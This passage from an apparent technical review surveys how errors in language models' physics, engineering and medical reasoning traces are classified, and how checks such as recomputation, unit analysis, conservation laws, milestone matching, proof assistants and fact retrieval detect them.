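The main thing to check about a convention is whether it is used consistently. One question in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which can mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm. The graders accepted either reading if the answer stated which one it used and kept to it. In another problem, DeepSeek v4 Pro got a minus sign in a relation between rotations where the question's definitions give a plus. A different convention could have produced the minus sign, but the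 model had kept to the question's definitions, so the sign was an error.

Zhao and colleagues accept a different convention only if the response states it. This makes sense when a grader sees only the final response, because an unstated convention looks just like a sign error. But someone with the full trace can check whether the model used the same convention elsewhere.

In practice, "false" often means "different from the answer key", and answer keys contain errors. Zhao and colleagues had language models solve and audit their problems, and the main audit corrected at least one reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems they released. A final review removed 75 other problems, 27 for a wrong reference answer and 27 for an ambiguous question or answer. But a model's disagreement with an audited key is weak evidence against the key. When the researchers rechecked 157 reference answers on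 which two related Qwen models had agreed with each other but not with the key, they confirmed only six errors in the key.

Graders are least consistent about steps that follow from an earlier error. Xu and colleagues describe a response in which Claude Opus 4.6 misread the spacing of peaks in a spectrum as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz. The model put its value into the correct formula and got a film thickness of 11.5 micrometers instead of about 50. GPT-5.2 gave that calculation half marks. In another response, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a wrong coefficient in an expression for heat and then integrated the expression correctly, but GPT-5.2 gave the integration no marks.

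It is better to record separately whether a step's conclusion is true and whether its inference is valid. Both of these later steps reach false conclusions through valid inferences, so the corrections belong at the misread spacing and the wrong coefficient. Locating only the first false step works when all the later errors follow from it, but it misses a second, independent error.

### One list for several taxonomies

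Eight kinds of error cover most of what the physics papers describe:

- A misread problem leads to a premise error, a claim that contradicts what the question states or shows.
- A knowledge error brings in a false claim about the world.
- A misapplied law is a true principle used where its conditions do not hold.
- An omitted effect is something that changes the answer and that the trace leaves out.
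- An unwarranted approximation simplifies more than the problem allows.
- An invalid inference draws a conclusion that does not follow from the steps before it.
- A calculation or unit error spoils the working after a correct setup.
- An incomplete derivation stops short of something the question requested.

Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and sorted them into six types. Zhao and colleagues sorted 173 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B into seven types. Zhang and colleagues sorted every incorrect subquestion from five models into four types. The table uses their 211 errors on "Reproduce" problems, which ask a model to derive published results without tools.

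| Kind of error | Xu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread problem | Physical perception, 31; geometric or visual, 8 | Figure misreading, 35; misunderstanding the question, 19 | No separate type |
| Knowledge error, misapplied law or omitted effect | Physical law, 25 | Lack of professional knowledge, 40 | Conceptual, 70 |
| Unwarranted approximation | No separate type | Non-existent assumptions, 19 | No separate type |
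| Invalid inference | No separate type | No separate type | Derivation, 10 |
| Calculation or unit error | Algebraic or symbolic, 18; numerical, 6 | Calculation, 28 | Calculation, 84 |
| Incomplete derivation | Incomplete derivation, 13 | Incomplete answer, 4 | Incomplete or unsupported, 47 |
| Other | None | Answer-form mismatch, 28 | None |

The match is approximate because the original types overlap. Each of the three papers briefly defines its types, but none names the people or models that assigned the labels or reports how often two labelers agreed. When a subquestion has several defects, Zhang and colleagues give it the first label that applies in the order conceptual, calculation, derivation, incomplete. This shifts counts from the other types to conceptual. The first column adds up to 101, which rounding can't explain in a sample of 100.

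No paper counts knowledge errors separately from misapplied laws, so these figures can't show how common each of them is.

Some of the labeled errors are not false steps. Zhao and colleagues use "answer-form mismatch" for cases where the physics is correct but the final answer isn't in the required form. In their example, Qwen3.5-9B correctly derived a minimum neutrino momentum of about 10 keV/*c*, then reported "≈ 0" with the derived value in brackets. The graders rejected the answer because it hedged between two values.

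Incomplete derivations make the difference between models especially large in research-level theory. Zhang and colleagues give these counts for the Reproduce problems, which have 279 subquestions in all:

| Model | All errors | Incomplete | Calculation | Conceptual | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 35 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | 4 | 29 | 11 | 3 |
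| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 44 | 9 | 13 | 19 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek v4 Pro have similar error totals, but nearly two thirds of GPT's errors are missing arguments or results. A checker that looked only for false claims might find nothing wrong with many of those 20 answers. Most of GLM-5.2's errors are in its calculations.

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained a small Qwen3 vision-language model on Olympiad problems and inspected 30 answers that had changed from wrong to right. The original model had three recurring faults. It failed to commit to a final answer, took shortcuts that gave the right units but the wrong result, or failed to combine information from several images. Since training had fixed all 30 answers, they provide little information about the errors that remained. Yang notes that the trained model still got graduate-level perturbation theory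 problems wrong.

### Errors that show in the text

A calculation error often conflicts with something else in the trace. The wrong heat coefficient above comes from a problem in which a gas expands from volume V₀/2 to V₀ while its pressure falls in a straight line from P₀ to P₀/2. The heat absorbed per unit of added volume should be

dQ/dV = 21P₀/4 − 6P₀V/V₀

The model wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4. It then found that the gas switches from absorbing heat to releasing it at a volume of 9V₀/8, which the gas never reaches. The correct value is 7V₀/8.

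The model's values for heat and work also conflict. It gave the heat absorbed as 9P₀V₀/8 and the work done as 3P₀V₀/8, but these must be equal, because pressure times volume is the same at the start and the end, and so the ideal gas has the same temperature and internal energy at both points. A reader could find the contradiction without knowing the right coefficient.

Unit errors can be just as visible. In a problem about electrons that light has knocked out of a metal, Claude Opus 4.6 took the radius of their circular path as 18 m instead of 18 cm. Their kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the radius, so it came out 10,000 times too large, at about 6,400 eV. Each photon supplied only about 3.55 eV. The work function, the energy needed to free an electron, is the photon energy minus the kinetic energy, so it would be negative, which is impossible.

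The model nevertheless reported 1.3 eV instead of the correct 2.90 eV. Its answer doesn't follow from the radius it wrote, so correcting the radius might not correct the answer. Xu and colleagues labeled this an algebraic or symbolic error, although their definition of a numerical mistake includes unit conversion.

Comparing a model's reasoning with the question is enough to reveal that the model misread the wording. One of Zhao and colleagues' problems describes molecules with two sites, each able to hold a gas particle in either of two energy states. Qwen3.5-9B assigned one energy to the first site and the other to the second, so the rest of its reasoning concerned a simpler system than the one in the question.

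Readers can in principle spot an invalid inference, because the text contains both the premises and the conclusion. DeepSeek v4 Pro concluded that three polynomials all had a root in common because each pair did. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first polynomial has roots 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the second has 1 and 1/4, and the third has 1/2 and 1/4. Each pair shares a root, but no root belongs to all three.

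In a physics example from Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to prove that the maximum energy density of black-body radiation is proportional to the fifth power of the temperature T. The model correctly recalled that the total energy density grows as T⁴, but wrongly inferred that the maximum does too. The total is the area under the spectrum. When the spectrum is plotted against wavelength, its width shrinks as 1/T, so its height must grow as T⁵ for the area to grow as T⁴. The model's "proof" ended with T⁴ instead of the T⁵ in the question, which should have been a warning.

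Both are invalid inferences, but Zhang and colleagues labeled the first a conceptual error and Xu and colleagues labeled the second a physical-perception error. A shared list of error types can standardize the names, but it can't change how each group labeled individual errors.

A reader can find missing work by comparing the trace with the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' problems required finding the paths of light rays by two methods, factorizing an expression and approximately solving a quadratic equation. DeepSeek v4 Pro completed the factorization, then wrote down the quadratic and asserted that its solutions agreed without solving it. The assertion was true, so a checker would have to notice that the calculation was missing.

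### Errors that leave no mark

A knowledge error can occur in an otherwise consistent trace. In one question, Xu and colleagues ask whether a country between 20°N and 50°N can launch an unpowered satellite that stays within its own airspace. Claude Opus 4.6 answered yes, assuming that the plane of the orbit can remain inside that band of latitudes. But the plane of any unpowered orbit passes through the center of the Earth, so the satellite travels as far south of the equator as north. A reader who doesn't know this would find nothing in the trace that contradicts the assumption.

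Misapplied laws are similar, because the formulas themselves look right. In one of Zhao and colleagues' problems, an iron rod of radius *R*, magnetized along its length with strength *M*, is bent into a ring with a narrow gap of width *w*. The question asks for the magnetic field at the center of the gap. Magnetized iron produces the same field as a current flowing over its surface. The strength and direction of that current are given by

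**K** = **M** × **n**

where **n** points straight out of the surface. The cross product is largest when the two directions are at right angles and zero when they are parallel.

On the curved side of the rod, the magnetization and **n** are at right angles, so a current of strength *M* circles the rod as in a coil. On the two cut faces they are parallel, so there is no current. The ring therefore acts like a complete coil with a short piece missing. The complete coil would give a field of μ₀M, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, and the missing piece reduces this by about μ₀Mw/(2R). The field in the gap is μ₀M(1 − w/(2R)), in the direction of the magnetization.

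Qwen3.5-9B instead placed current sheets of strength *M* on the two cut faces, with the currents flowing in opposite directions. It correctly calculated that two such sheets give a field of μ₀M between them, and concluded that the field points against the magnetization. The value *M* is right for the curved side but not for the faces. The size of the field is also nearly right because the gap is narrow, so a checker that recomputed the arithmetic or compared only magnitudes could miss the mistake.

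When a model omits an effect, its reasoning may contain no false sentence. Another part of the satellite question asks how long a rocket engine can hold a satellite above 40°N, at the distance where an ordinary orbit takes one day. The part of gravity directed toward the Earth's axis keeps the satellite circling once a day, so the engine has to balance only the part parallel to the axis, which is sin 40°, or about 64%, of the total. Claude Opus 4.6 left the factor of sin 40° out of its formula.

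To test whether such an omission caused the wrong answer, an experimenter has to insert the missing factor, since there is no wrong value to replace. In this trace, inserting it might not correct the answer, because the model must also have made an arithmetic error. The correct time is 21.5 hours, and the formula without the factor gives about 13.8, but the model reported 27.9. Xu and colleagues gave the whole answer one label, "physical law error".

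A reader who sees only text can miss a model's misreading of a figure. In another of Zhao and colleagues' problems, a diagram of two cylinders labels the inner radius *b* and the outer one *a*. Qwen3.5-9B treated *a* as the inner radius, as is more usual, which reversed the signs of the charges and the direction of the field. Its derivation would have been correct for a diagram with the usual labels. The judge model in that study received no figures, so it could detect that the answer differed from the key but could not identify the cause.

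### Chemistry and biology

All of these counts come from physics. The definition also works in chemistry and biology, but the line between a knowledge error and a misapplied law is harder to draw there because many useful rules have exceptions. For example, hydrogen bromide normally adds to propene to form 2-bromopropane, but with peroxides present the main product is 1-bromopropane. A model that gives 2-bromopropane even with peroxides present has misapplied a sound rule, but if it writes that peroxides make no difference, it has made a knowledge error.

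The Hardy–Weinberg formula predicts how common each genotype will be from how common the gene variants are. It assumes random mating, so it gives the wrong proportions for a heavily inbred population even if the arithmetic is correct. "Mitochondria come from the mother" is true of most animals, but in some mussels males also inherit them from the father. A checker has to judge that statement by how the trace uses it, because it is acceptable as a generalization about animals but false as a premise about those mussels.

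### Why the shares are not comparable

The studies in the first table used different models and problems, and only two of them included figures, so the table is weak evidence that models misread problems more than they miscalculate on Olympiad questions and do the opposite in research-level theory. Some apparent misreadings may also result from the way a problem is worded. Yang tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59 Olympiad problems in the original Estonian and in English translation, and the model got 30.5% right in Estonian and 13.6% in English.

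The samples also depend on which judge grades the answers. When Yang replaced the judge model with another, some scores rose by as much as 37 percentage points. An answer that one judge accepts is left out of the error analysis, even if a stricter judge would have marked it wrong.

Zhao and colleagues narrowed their sample further by excluding 90 of the 208 problems that Qwen3.5-9B failed: 41 in which it ran out of space and 49 without a clearly identifiable error of the kinds they were counting. The 173 answers come from the remaining 118 problems. Figure misreading is the second most common type by number of answers, with 35, but 17 of those come from two circuit problems. By number of problems, it is the least common of the six main types, with 14, compared with 31 for lack of professional knowledge.

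Giving each answer a single label hides errors that occur together, as in the satellite trace. The label can also depend on whether the labeler looks for the earliest error, the most serious one, or the first type on a fixed list that applies.

Even for the same models and problems, one type of error can make up a larger share of all errors while its count barely changes. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers to "Discover" problems, which change the conditions of a published theory. The models wrote one answer in each pair without tools and the other with tools, which for most models included a Python interpreter and a search of research papers. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose only from 70 to 75. The conceptual share of all errors rose from 24% to 36%, mainly because there were fewer errors of other kinds. The two settings also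 allowed different amounts of reasoning, so the tools may not explain the whole change.

Finally, all of these samples consist of failures, so they can't show how many correct answers contain a false step, or how often each kind of false step leads to a wrong answer. A kind of error that usually doesn't lead to a wrong answer would be rare in these samples even if it were common in models' reasoning.

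## Recomputing the numbers and checking physical constraints

A false step often conflicts with something a program can calculate, such as a sum in the same trace, a conservation law or the known solution to the problem. The errors the program can find depend mostly on what it can compare the trace with.

| Check | What the program needs besides the trace | An error it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute each displayed calculation | Nothing | 300 × 0.630 = 198 |
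| Compare units | What each symbol stands for | A force set equal to mass times velocity |
| Test limiting cases | The right behavior in the limit | A gas that heats up as it pushes a piston out |
| Test conservation laws and physical bounds | What enters and leaves the system | A gas that loses energy although none can leave |
| Match intermediate values | A correct solution | A heat-capacity ratio of 7/5 for helium |

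### True equations and a wrong plan

A program recomputes the arithmetic by picking out the equations in a trace, evaluating the left side of each and comparing the result with the right side. This takes little compute and needs no answer key, but it finds only arithmetic slips.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how much such a program misses. It used reasoning traces from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school word problems on the first attempt. In 67.1% of the failed traces, every equation was true.

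In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true. The mistake was multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, which a reader can find only by checking the equations against the question.

Besides arithmetic, Hegde's detector checked whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether every other number came from an earlier step, and whether the trace calculated the kind of quantity requested. Given a random wrong trace and a random correct one, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 74.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. But it flagged only 12% of the traces with a wrong plan and sound arithmetic, compared with 18.3% of correct traces. When a wrong plan is carried out carefully, its equations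 are true and its numbers are well sourced, just as in a correct trace, so a program that compares the trace only with itself finds no error. The free-expansion trace also combines a wrong plan with correct arithmetic, since 300 × 2^(−2/3) is 189.

The program can also raise false alarms. For example, it flags "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48" for a false equation, even though the model corrected it.

To get evidence from outside the trace, Hegde turned each trace into a small program and ran it on a changed question. For the egg trace, the program returns 205 when the price is raised to $5, but the model answered 450 to the same question. Such a mismatch counts against the trace. Among the 847 traces Hegde could test, it occurred for 83.6% of the wrong ones, but also for 45.5% of the correct ones. A match was better evidence, since 60.6% of the traces with a match were correct, compared with 31.6%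 of all those tested.

This test checks whether the model follows the procedure it wrote down, which is only indirect evidence that its answers are correct. A model that always wrongly uses the piston formula for a gas rushing into a vacuum would pass. If the starting temperature were changed to 400 K, the extracted program and the model would both give 252 K. Hegde acknowledges this limitation and notes that the test would be less useful for a model whose errors are more systematic than LLaMA-2's.

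Finding errors also did little to improve accuracy in this study. When the model retried 540 flagged questions, it corrected 58 of its 473 wrong answers but changed 50 of its 67 correct answers to wrong ones.

### Comparing units

A program that compares units stores each quantity's unit as a set of powers of the base units, such as kilograms, meters and seconds. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers. Quantities that the trace adds, subtracts or sets equal must have the same powers. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a compiler, which translates code and checks it before it runs, accepts *F* − *ma* because force and mass times acceleration both have units of kg·m/s². It rejects *F* − *mv* because mass times velocity has units of kg·m/s. The same logic can determine an unknown unit. The software in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) raises an error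 when two terms of a sum have different dimensions, so in one example a constant in the equation must have dimensions of inverse length.

The program first needs the meaning of each symbol, which a model's derivation may explain somewhere in the prose. *T* could be a temperature or the period of a pendulum. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system for discovering scaling laws, a language model assigns the units and the system compares them with retrieved records.

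Units can sometimes expose a wrong plan. If a program treats eggs as a unit, 16 eggs times 3 eggs gives 48 square eggs, and it can't subtract 3 eggs from that. But a unit check misses every mistake in a number that has no unit. The heat-capacity ratio is one heat capacity divided by another, so its units cancel and the check accepts both 7/5 and 5/3. It would also miss the omitted sin 40° in the satellite problem.

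Models also leave out factors of this kind in practical work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, including how long a radiotherapy machine's beam should run, measured in "monitor units". In some of these problems, the machine's calibration point is 100 + *d* centimeters from the radiation source, but the point to be treated is 100 cm away. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the calculation needs a factor of ((100 + *d*)/100)². Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of 20 problems. In 5 of those answers it wrote that no such correction was necessary, and in the other 14 it didn't mention one. Leaving out the factor makes the result 3.0–6.5% too high but doesn't change its units.

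Unit errors also seem to be rare. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 520 problems in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Unit errors made up less than 2%, and the most common error was misusing a concept or physical model. GPT-4o's labels are only a rough guide, but they suggest that even a perfect unit check would find few of the models' mistakes on these problems.

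### Testing limiting cases

Another check is to set a variable to an extreme value for which the right answer is obvious. This is called checking limiting cases, and it is one of six strategies for understanding equations that Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sensemaking of physics equations*. They surveyed 31 physicists, who judged it harder for students than checking units. It is also harder to automate. A computer can easily take the limit of a formula, but someone has to choose a useful limit and know what should happen there.

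Suppose a model inverts the volume ratio in the piston problem and finds that the gas warms from 300 K to 476 K. If the final volume equals the initial one, the inverted formula correctly gives 300 K, so checking that case doesn't reveal the error. If the final volume is enormous, the formula gives an enormous temperature, which can't be right for a gas that loses energy by pushing a piston. The 7/5 mistake passes both tests, because with either heat capacity ratio the temperature stays at 300 K for no expansion and falls toward zero for a very large one.

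The choice of limit also matters for the moving observer in the previous section. Checking the familiar low-speed limit won't reveal the missing factor, but checking the point of closest approach will if the observer is moving fast.

### An energy balance for the gas

Conservation laws can reveal the error in the free-expansion trace. For any process, the first law of thermodynamics says

Δ*U* = *Q* − *W*

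where Δ*U* is the change in the gas's internal energy, *Q* is the heat that enters and *W* is the work the gas does. One mole of a monatomic ideal gas has an internal energy of (3/2)*RT*, with *R* = 8.314 J/K per mole. The trace has the gas cooling from 300 K to 189 K, so

Δ*U* = 1.5 × 8.314 × (189 − 300) ≈ −1,384 J

In a free expansion, *Q* and *W* are both zero, so Δ*U* must be zero too. The trace's answer of 189 K implies that the gas lost 1,384 J of internal energy, but the temperature must stay at 300 K. The same answer passes this check in the piston problem, because there the gas does 1,384 J of work.

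The program has to get *W* = 0 from the problem. If it instead calculates the work from the trace's own formula, it will find 1,384 J of work that was never done, and the energy will seem to balance.

The wrong heat-capacity ratio can go undetected in the same way. In the piston problem, a model that uses 7/5 calculates that the gas cools to 227 K. A gas with that ratio has a heat capacity of (5/2)*R*, so it would lose about 1,510 J of internal energy, which matches the work calculated with the same ratio. The wrong answer is therefore consistent with conservation of energy. The program can detect the error only if it uses the correct heat capacity for helium, (3/2)*R*. The gas then loses only 906 J of internal energy, which isn't enough for 1,510 J of work.

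Physical bounds are weaker checks than balances. The temperature of 189 K in the free-expansion trace is above absolute zero and not unusual for a gas. The trace also passes a check of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated gas can't decrease. The cooling lowers the entropy exactly as much as the larger volume raises it, so the total change is zero. To catch the error, the program would need a rule that a free expansion is irreversible and must therefore increase the entropy.

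Nusrat measured how well a simple plausibility check works on worksheets with planted errors. The check did no calculation and flagged any final result outside the middle 95% of correct results for that type of problem. It caught 37% of 150 planted errors and flagged 5% of 150 correct results. Most of the planted errors were large, with 55% changing the result by more than a fifth. The check would presumably do worse on smaller errors, such as the 3.0–6.5% errors from the missing distance factor.

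Some systems leave physical checks to a language model. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to check solutions to engineering problems for negative absolute temperatures, invalid units and violated conservation laws, and a failure reduces the solution's score by 10%. This can cover problems for which nobody has programmed a balance check, but it relies on the judge to detect the violation.

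### Matching a known derivation

A program can check much more if it has a correct solution. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of engineering problems built for this purpose. Experts wrote 150 short programs, called templates, covering chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template picks realistic values, solves the problem and writes out the question and a worked solution, so the researchers know every intermediate value. They call the intermediate values not given in the question *milestones*.

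An error in a template would appear in every problem it generates, so three experts reviewed each template. The researchers mixed in 20 templates with planted defects, such as a wrong exponent in a formula for water flow, and every expert rejected every defective template they saw. Three language models had already screened the real templates, but in the first round at least two of the three experts rejected 15 of the 147 that had passed. The researchers revised the templates until all three experts approved each one.

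Eleven models then answered 15 versions of each problem, which produced 24,750 responses. To decide whether a final answer is right, the program uses this rule:

|*c*ŷ − *y*| ≤ max(0.002|*y*|, min(*c* *u*(ŷ), 0.01|*y*|), *u*(*y*))

Here *y* is the correct value, ŷ is the model's value, *c* converts between units, and *u* is one unit in the last digit shown in a value. An answer passes if it is within 0.2% of the correct value or off by no more than one in the last digit of either value. The allowance based on the model's last digit is capped at 1%. If the correct temperature were 189.0 K, 190 K would pass and 227 K would fail. The rule is slightly lenient. It accepted 3.44 minutes when the correct value was 3.45, although both experts who read that answer called it wrong.

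The program searches the whole response for each milestone value and accepts a difference of up to 0.5%. It ignores the name and unit beside the number, so 18 m counts as a match for 18 cm. Some numbers also match by coincidence. When the researchers compared wrong answers with the milestones of a different version of the same problem, up to 18% matched.

A correct solution can miss milestones by using a different method from the worked solution. One problem asks how fast a fluid is rotating at a point, which requires the difference between two derivatives. The worked solution evaluates the derivatives separately as 2.6 and −1.3, then subtracts to get 3.9. A model combined them algebraically into 3*x* and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its derivation was correct, but it reached only one of three milestones. When the program can't find a milestone, a language model decides whether the response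 reached it in another form, didn't need it or missed it. Only milestones the response reached count toward the score.

The program also recomputes displayed calculations. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the result should be 0.95263.

To validate these checks, the researchers had experts label every step in 300 responses from five other models. The program agreed with the experts about the final answer in 93.0% of responses. It found 92.4% of the milestones that the experts said a response had reached, and 92.7% of its matches were right. The researchers also used these responses to choose the program's settings, so it may be somewhat less accurate on new responses.

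### Slips in correct answers

The best models scored 97–99% on final answers, but many of their derivations contained wrong calculations. The program flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers, 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B, a weaker model. An expert reviewed 189 flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. The rates don't show which model miscalculates least often, because the program could read about ten calculations per response from Qwen3-235B and only about three from DeepSeek.

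Most of the flawed steps behind correct answers went undetected. The experts marked 178 such steps in the 300 validation responses. Together, the arithmetic check and a language model that judged the remaining steps found only 36% of the 178, and about 70% of the steps they flagged were really flawed. That result uses an earlier record of the arithmetic flags. The final version of the arithmetic check found 42.7% by itself, and 82% of its flags were right. Even 42.7% is low, since 175 of the 178 flawed steps were calculation slips, which the check is meant to find. It recomputes only calculations that it can parse, and it skips symbolic ones.

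A known solution doesn't settle every case either. Nusrat had two programs solve 60,000 medical-physics problems, and their answers agreed almost perfectly. But both programs followed the same specification, and Nusrat later found that the specification departed from an official radiation-shielding report on one point and left another point open. The grader had marked 12 answers wrong because they followed the report.

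The tolerance can hide errors too. In the hardest calibration problems, Nusrat's grader never detected when either of two small correction factors was left out, because the final answer stayed within 0.5%. Matching intermediate values would help here if the missing factor were one of the milestones.

### Misstated rules behind right numbers

Only three of the flawed steps in correct answers were something other than a calculation slip, too few to show whether the checks can find a false principle. Gull and colleagues therefore planted some. They took 60 sound responses and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each, without changing any digits. In one response, a model had calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of channel wall it touches:

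*R* = *A*/*P* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m

The researchers changed *A*/*P* to *P*/*A* and left the rest unchanged. The arithmetic is still right, the value still matches the milestone, and so does the final answer. The program's checks found none of the 60 misstated rules.

Four language models, shown the altered steps, did better but still missed most of them. The researchers also planted 60 one-digit slips for comparison:

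| Judge | Misstated rules labeled as errors | One-digit slips labeled as errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

MiMo's total is lower because some of its calls returned no reply. The judges missed the false rules, but none of them flagged the unaltered steps. Also counting a vaguer label, for irrelevant or nonsensical steps, raises the best result to 33 of 60.

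A unit check could have found the error in the hydraulic radius. *P*/*A* is a length divided by an area, so its unit is 1/m, but the step gives the result in meters. A unit check would not find a misstated rule with the right units, such as one with a missing factor of 2.

These planted rules have no effect on the answer. If a model had divided *P* by *A*, it would have got 1.157 instead of 0.864, which doesn't match the milestone. The experiment therefore shows how well the checks find false statements that the model did not rely on. A false rule that the model does use will usually change a number, and a program with a known solution is much more likely to find it.

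Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, recommends planting errors that are consistent throughout but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside its range. These are harder to find than a flipped sign, which can be found by checking the algebra. The free-expansion trace contains an error of this kind, but the experiment with misstated rules doesn't show how often the checks would catch one.

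### What experts found behind wrong answers

Three experts also read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models and picked the most fundamental error in each, so a wrong formula took priority over a later slip. The table gives the majority verdicts, with "conceptual" covering invented facts, wrong setups and wrong formulas.

| Model | Answers read | Calculation | Conceptual | Sign | No error |
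|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |

Calculation errors accounted for 87 of the 137 answers (64%). Conceptual errors made up 8% of the experts' individual verdicts on easy problems but about a third on intermediate and advanced ones. The experts cited a unit error in only one of 411 verdicts.

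This seems to contradict Hegde's finding that two thirds of failed traces contain no false equation. But LLaMA-2 is a much weaker model and often misunderstood what a word problem was asking. Some of the engineering questions also state the formula to use, which leaves less room for a wrong plan. The number of errors a program can find by recomputing the arithmetic therefore depends on the model and the problems.

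Most wrong answers were partly right. Those from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46–59% of the milestones, and for one of these models, a quarter of the wrong answers contained all of them. When a wrong answer contains every milestone, the error must come near the end or in something the milestones don't cover. A missing milestone gives a reader a place to start looking for the error.

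### Proof assistants and simulations

A proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic of a derivation instead of its numbers. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) give a small example in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. They define a particle by its mass, its velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They define its kinetic energy as ½*mv*², and Lean confirms that this is never negative. The proof would still work if they had forgotten the ½, because *mv*² is never negative either.

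Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions are right for the system. Lean checks only the first. The mistranslated design by Max failed on the second, and the free-expansion trace fails on the third.

Formalizing that trace could still help. A theorem for the piston formula would need to assume that the expansion is reversible. To apply it to a gas rushing into a vacuum, the model would have to either prove that this expansion is reversible, which is impossible if the definitions are right, or assume it. Lean would accept the assumption, but the false claim would now be written out, and a reader could compare it with the problem.

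Formalization has already exposed mistakes in published physics. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields, in which a condition for stability missed some edge cases. Such examples show that formalization can catch errors, but not what share of the errors in models' reasoning it would catch. *Lean4Physics* (2025) provides a library of units and theorems for college physics, and tests how well models reason in Lean with and without it. This measures whether a model can write a formal solution, which is different from finding errors in an informal one. A model may also fail to formalize a correct derivation, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a step is false.

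A simulation can test a result without following the derivation. To check the gas, a program could track many particles bouncing in a box. If one wall is a piston that moves outward, the particles rebound from it more slowly than they arrived, and the gas cools. If the program instead removes a partition and lets the particles fly into an empty space, they keep their speeds, and the temperature stays at 300 K. The simulation is only useful if it includes the right walls. A model that has mistaken the free expansion for a piston problem might well simulate a piston, and the result would match its wrong answer.

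## Checking the stated facts against recorded knowledge

A checker needs the right value from an outside source to find a false heat-capacity ratio that is consistent with the rest of the trace. Most questions people ask a model don't come with a worked solution, so the checker has to look up each fact in a textbook, in a database or on the web.

### From a trace to a verdict

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, give an example of an error that a reference book would expose. The question was what normal blood flow in the veins of the leg looks like on a Doppler ultrasound scan. The model wrote that the flow is triphasic, with three phases in each heartbeat, and gave that as its answer. Triphasic flow is typical of arteries in the limbs, while flow in the veins is monophasic. A checker could find the error like this:

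1. Split the trace into steps, either at markers such as "Step 5" or by having a language model divide the text.
2. Pull out each claim about the world. "This triphasic pattern is due to the valves" contains two claims, that the flow is triphasic and that valves cause the pattern.
3. Turn each claim into a query, such as "What is the normal pattern of blood flow in the leg veins?"
4. Retrieve passages that might answer the query.
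5. Judge whether the passages support the claim or contradict it.

Each claim must make sense by itself, because the search program doesn't see the rest of the trace. The fact checker described in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) therefore splits compound sentences into single facts and replaces pronouns with what they refer to. It also stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning, which cuts the number of searches by about 85%. The test for whether two claims match has to be strict, since "nitrogen has a ratio of 7/5" and "helium has a ratio of 7/5" differ by only one word but mean different things.

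### Facts and inferences

Some steps contain no fact to look up. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset built around the distinction between *attribution steps* and *logical steps*. An attribution step introduces a fact that needs an outside source, and a logical step draws a conclusion from earlier steps. A step can also do both.

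In one example, a trace gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures. The annotators who judged logic therefore assumed that the stated facts were true, and checking those facts was a separate task.

The main part of REVEAL contains 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total, from three language models of that period. Annotators compared each of the 1,979 attribution steps with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. They judged 1,063 of the 1,250 logical steps to be correct, but found only 200 of the 1,002 answers correct throughout. The true share is probably higher, because a true statement fails if none of the paragraphs it is compared with supports it.

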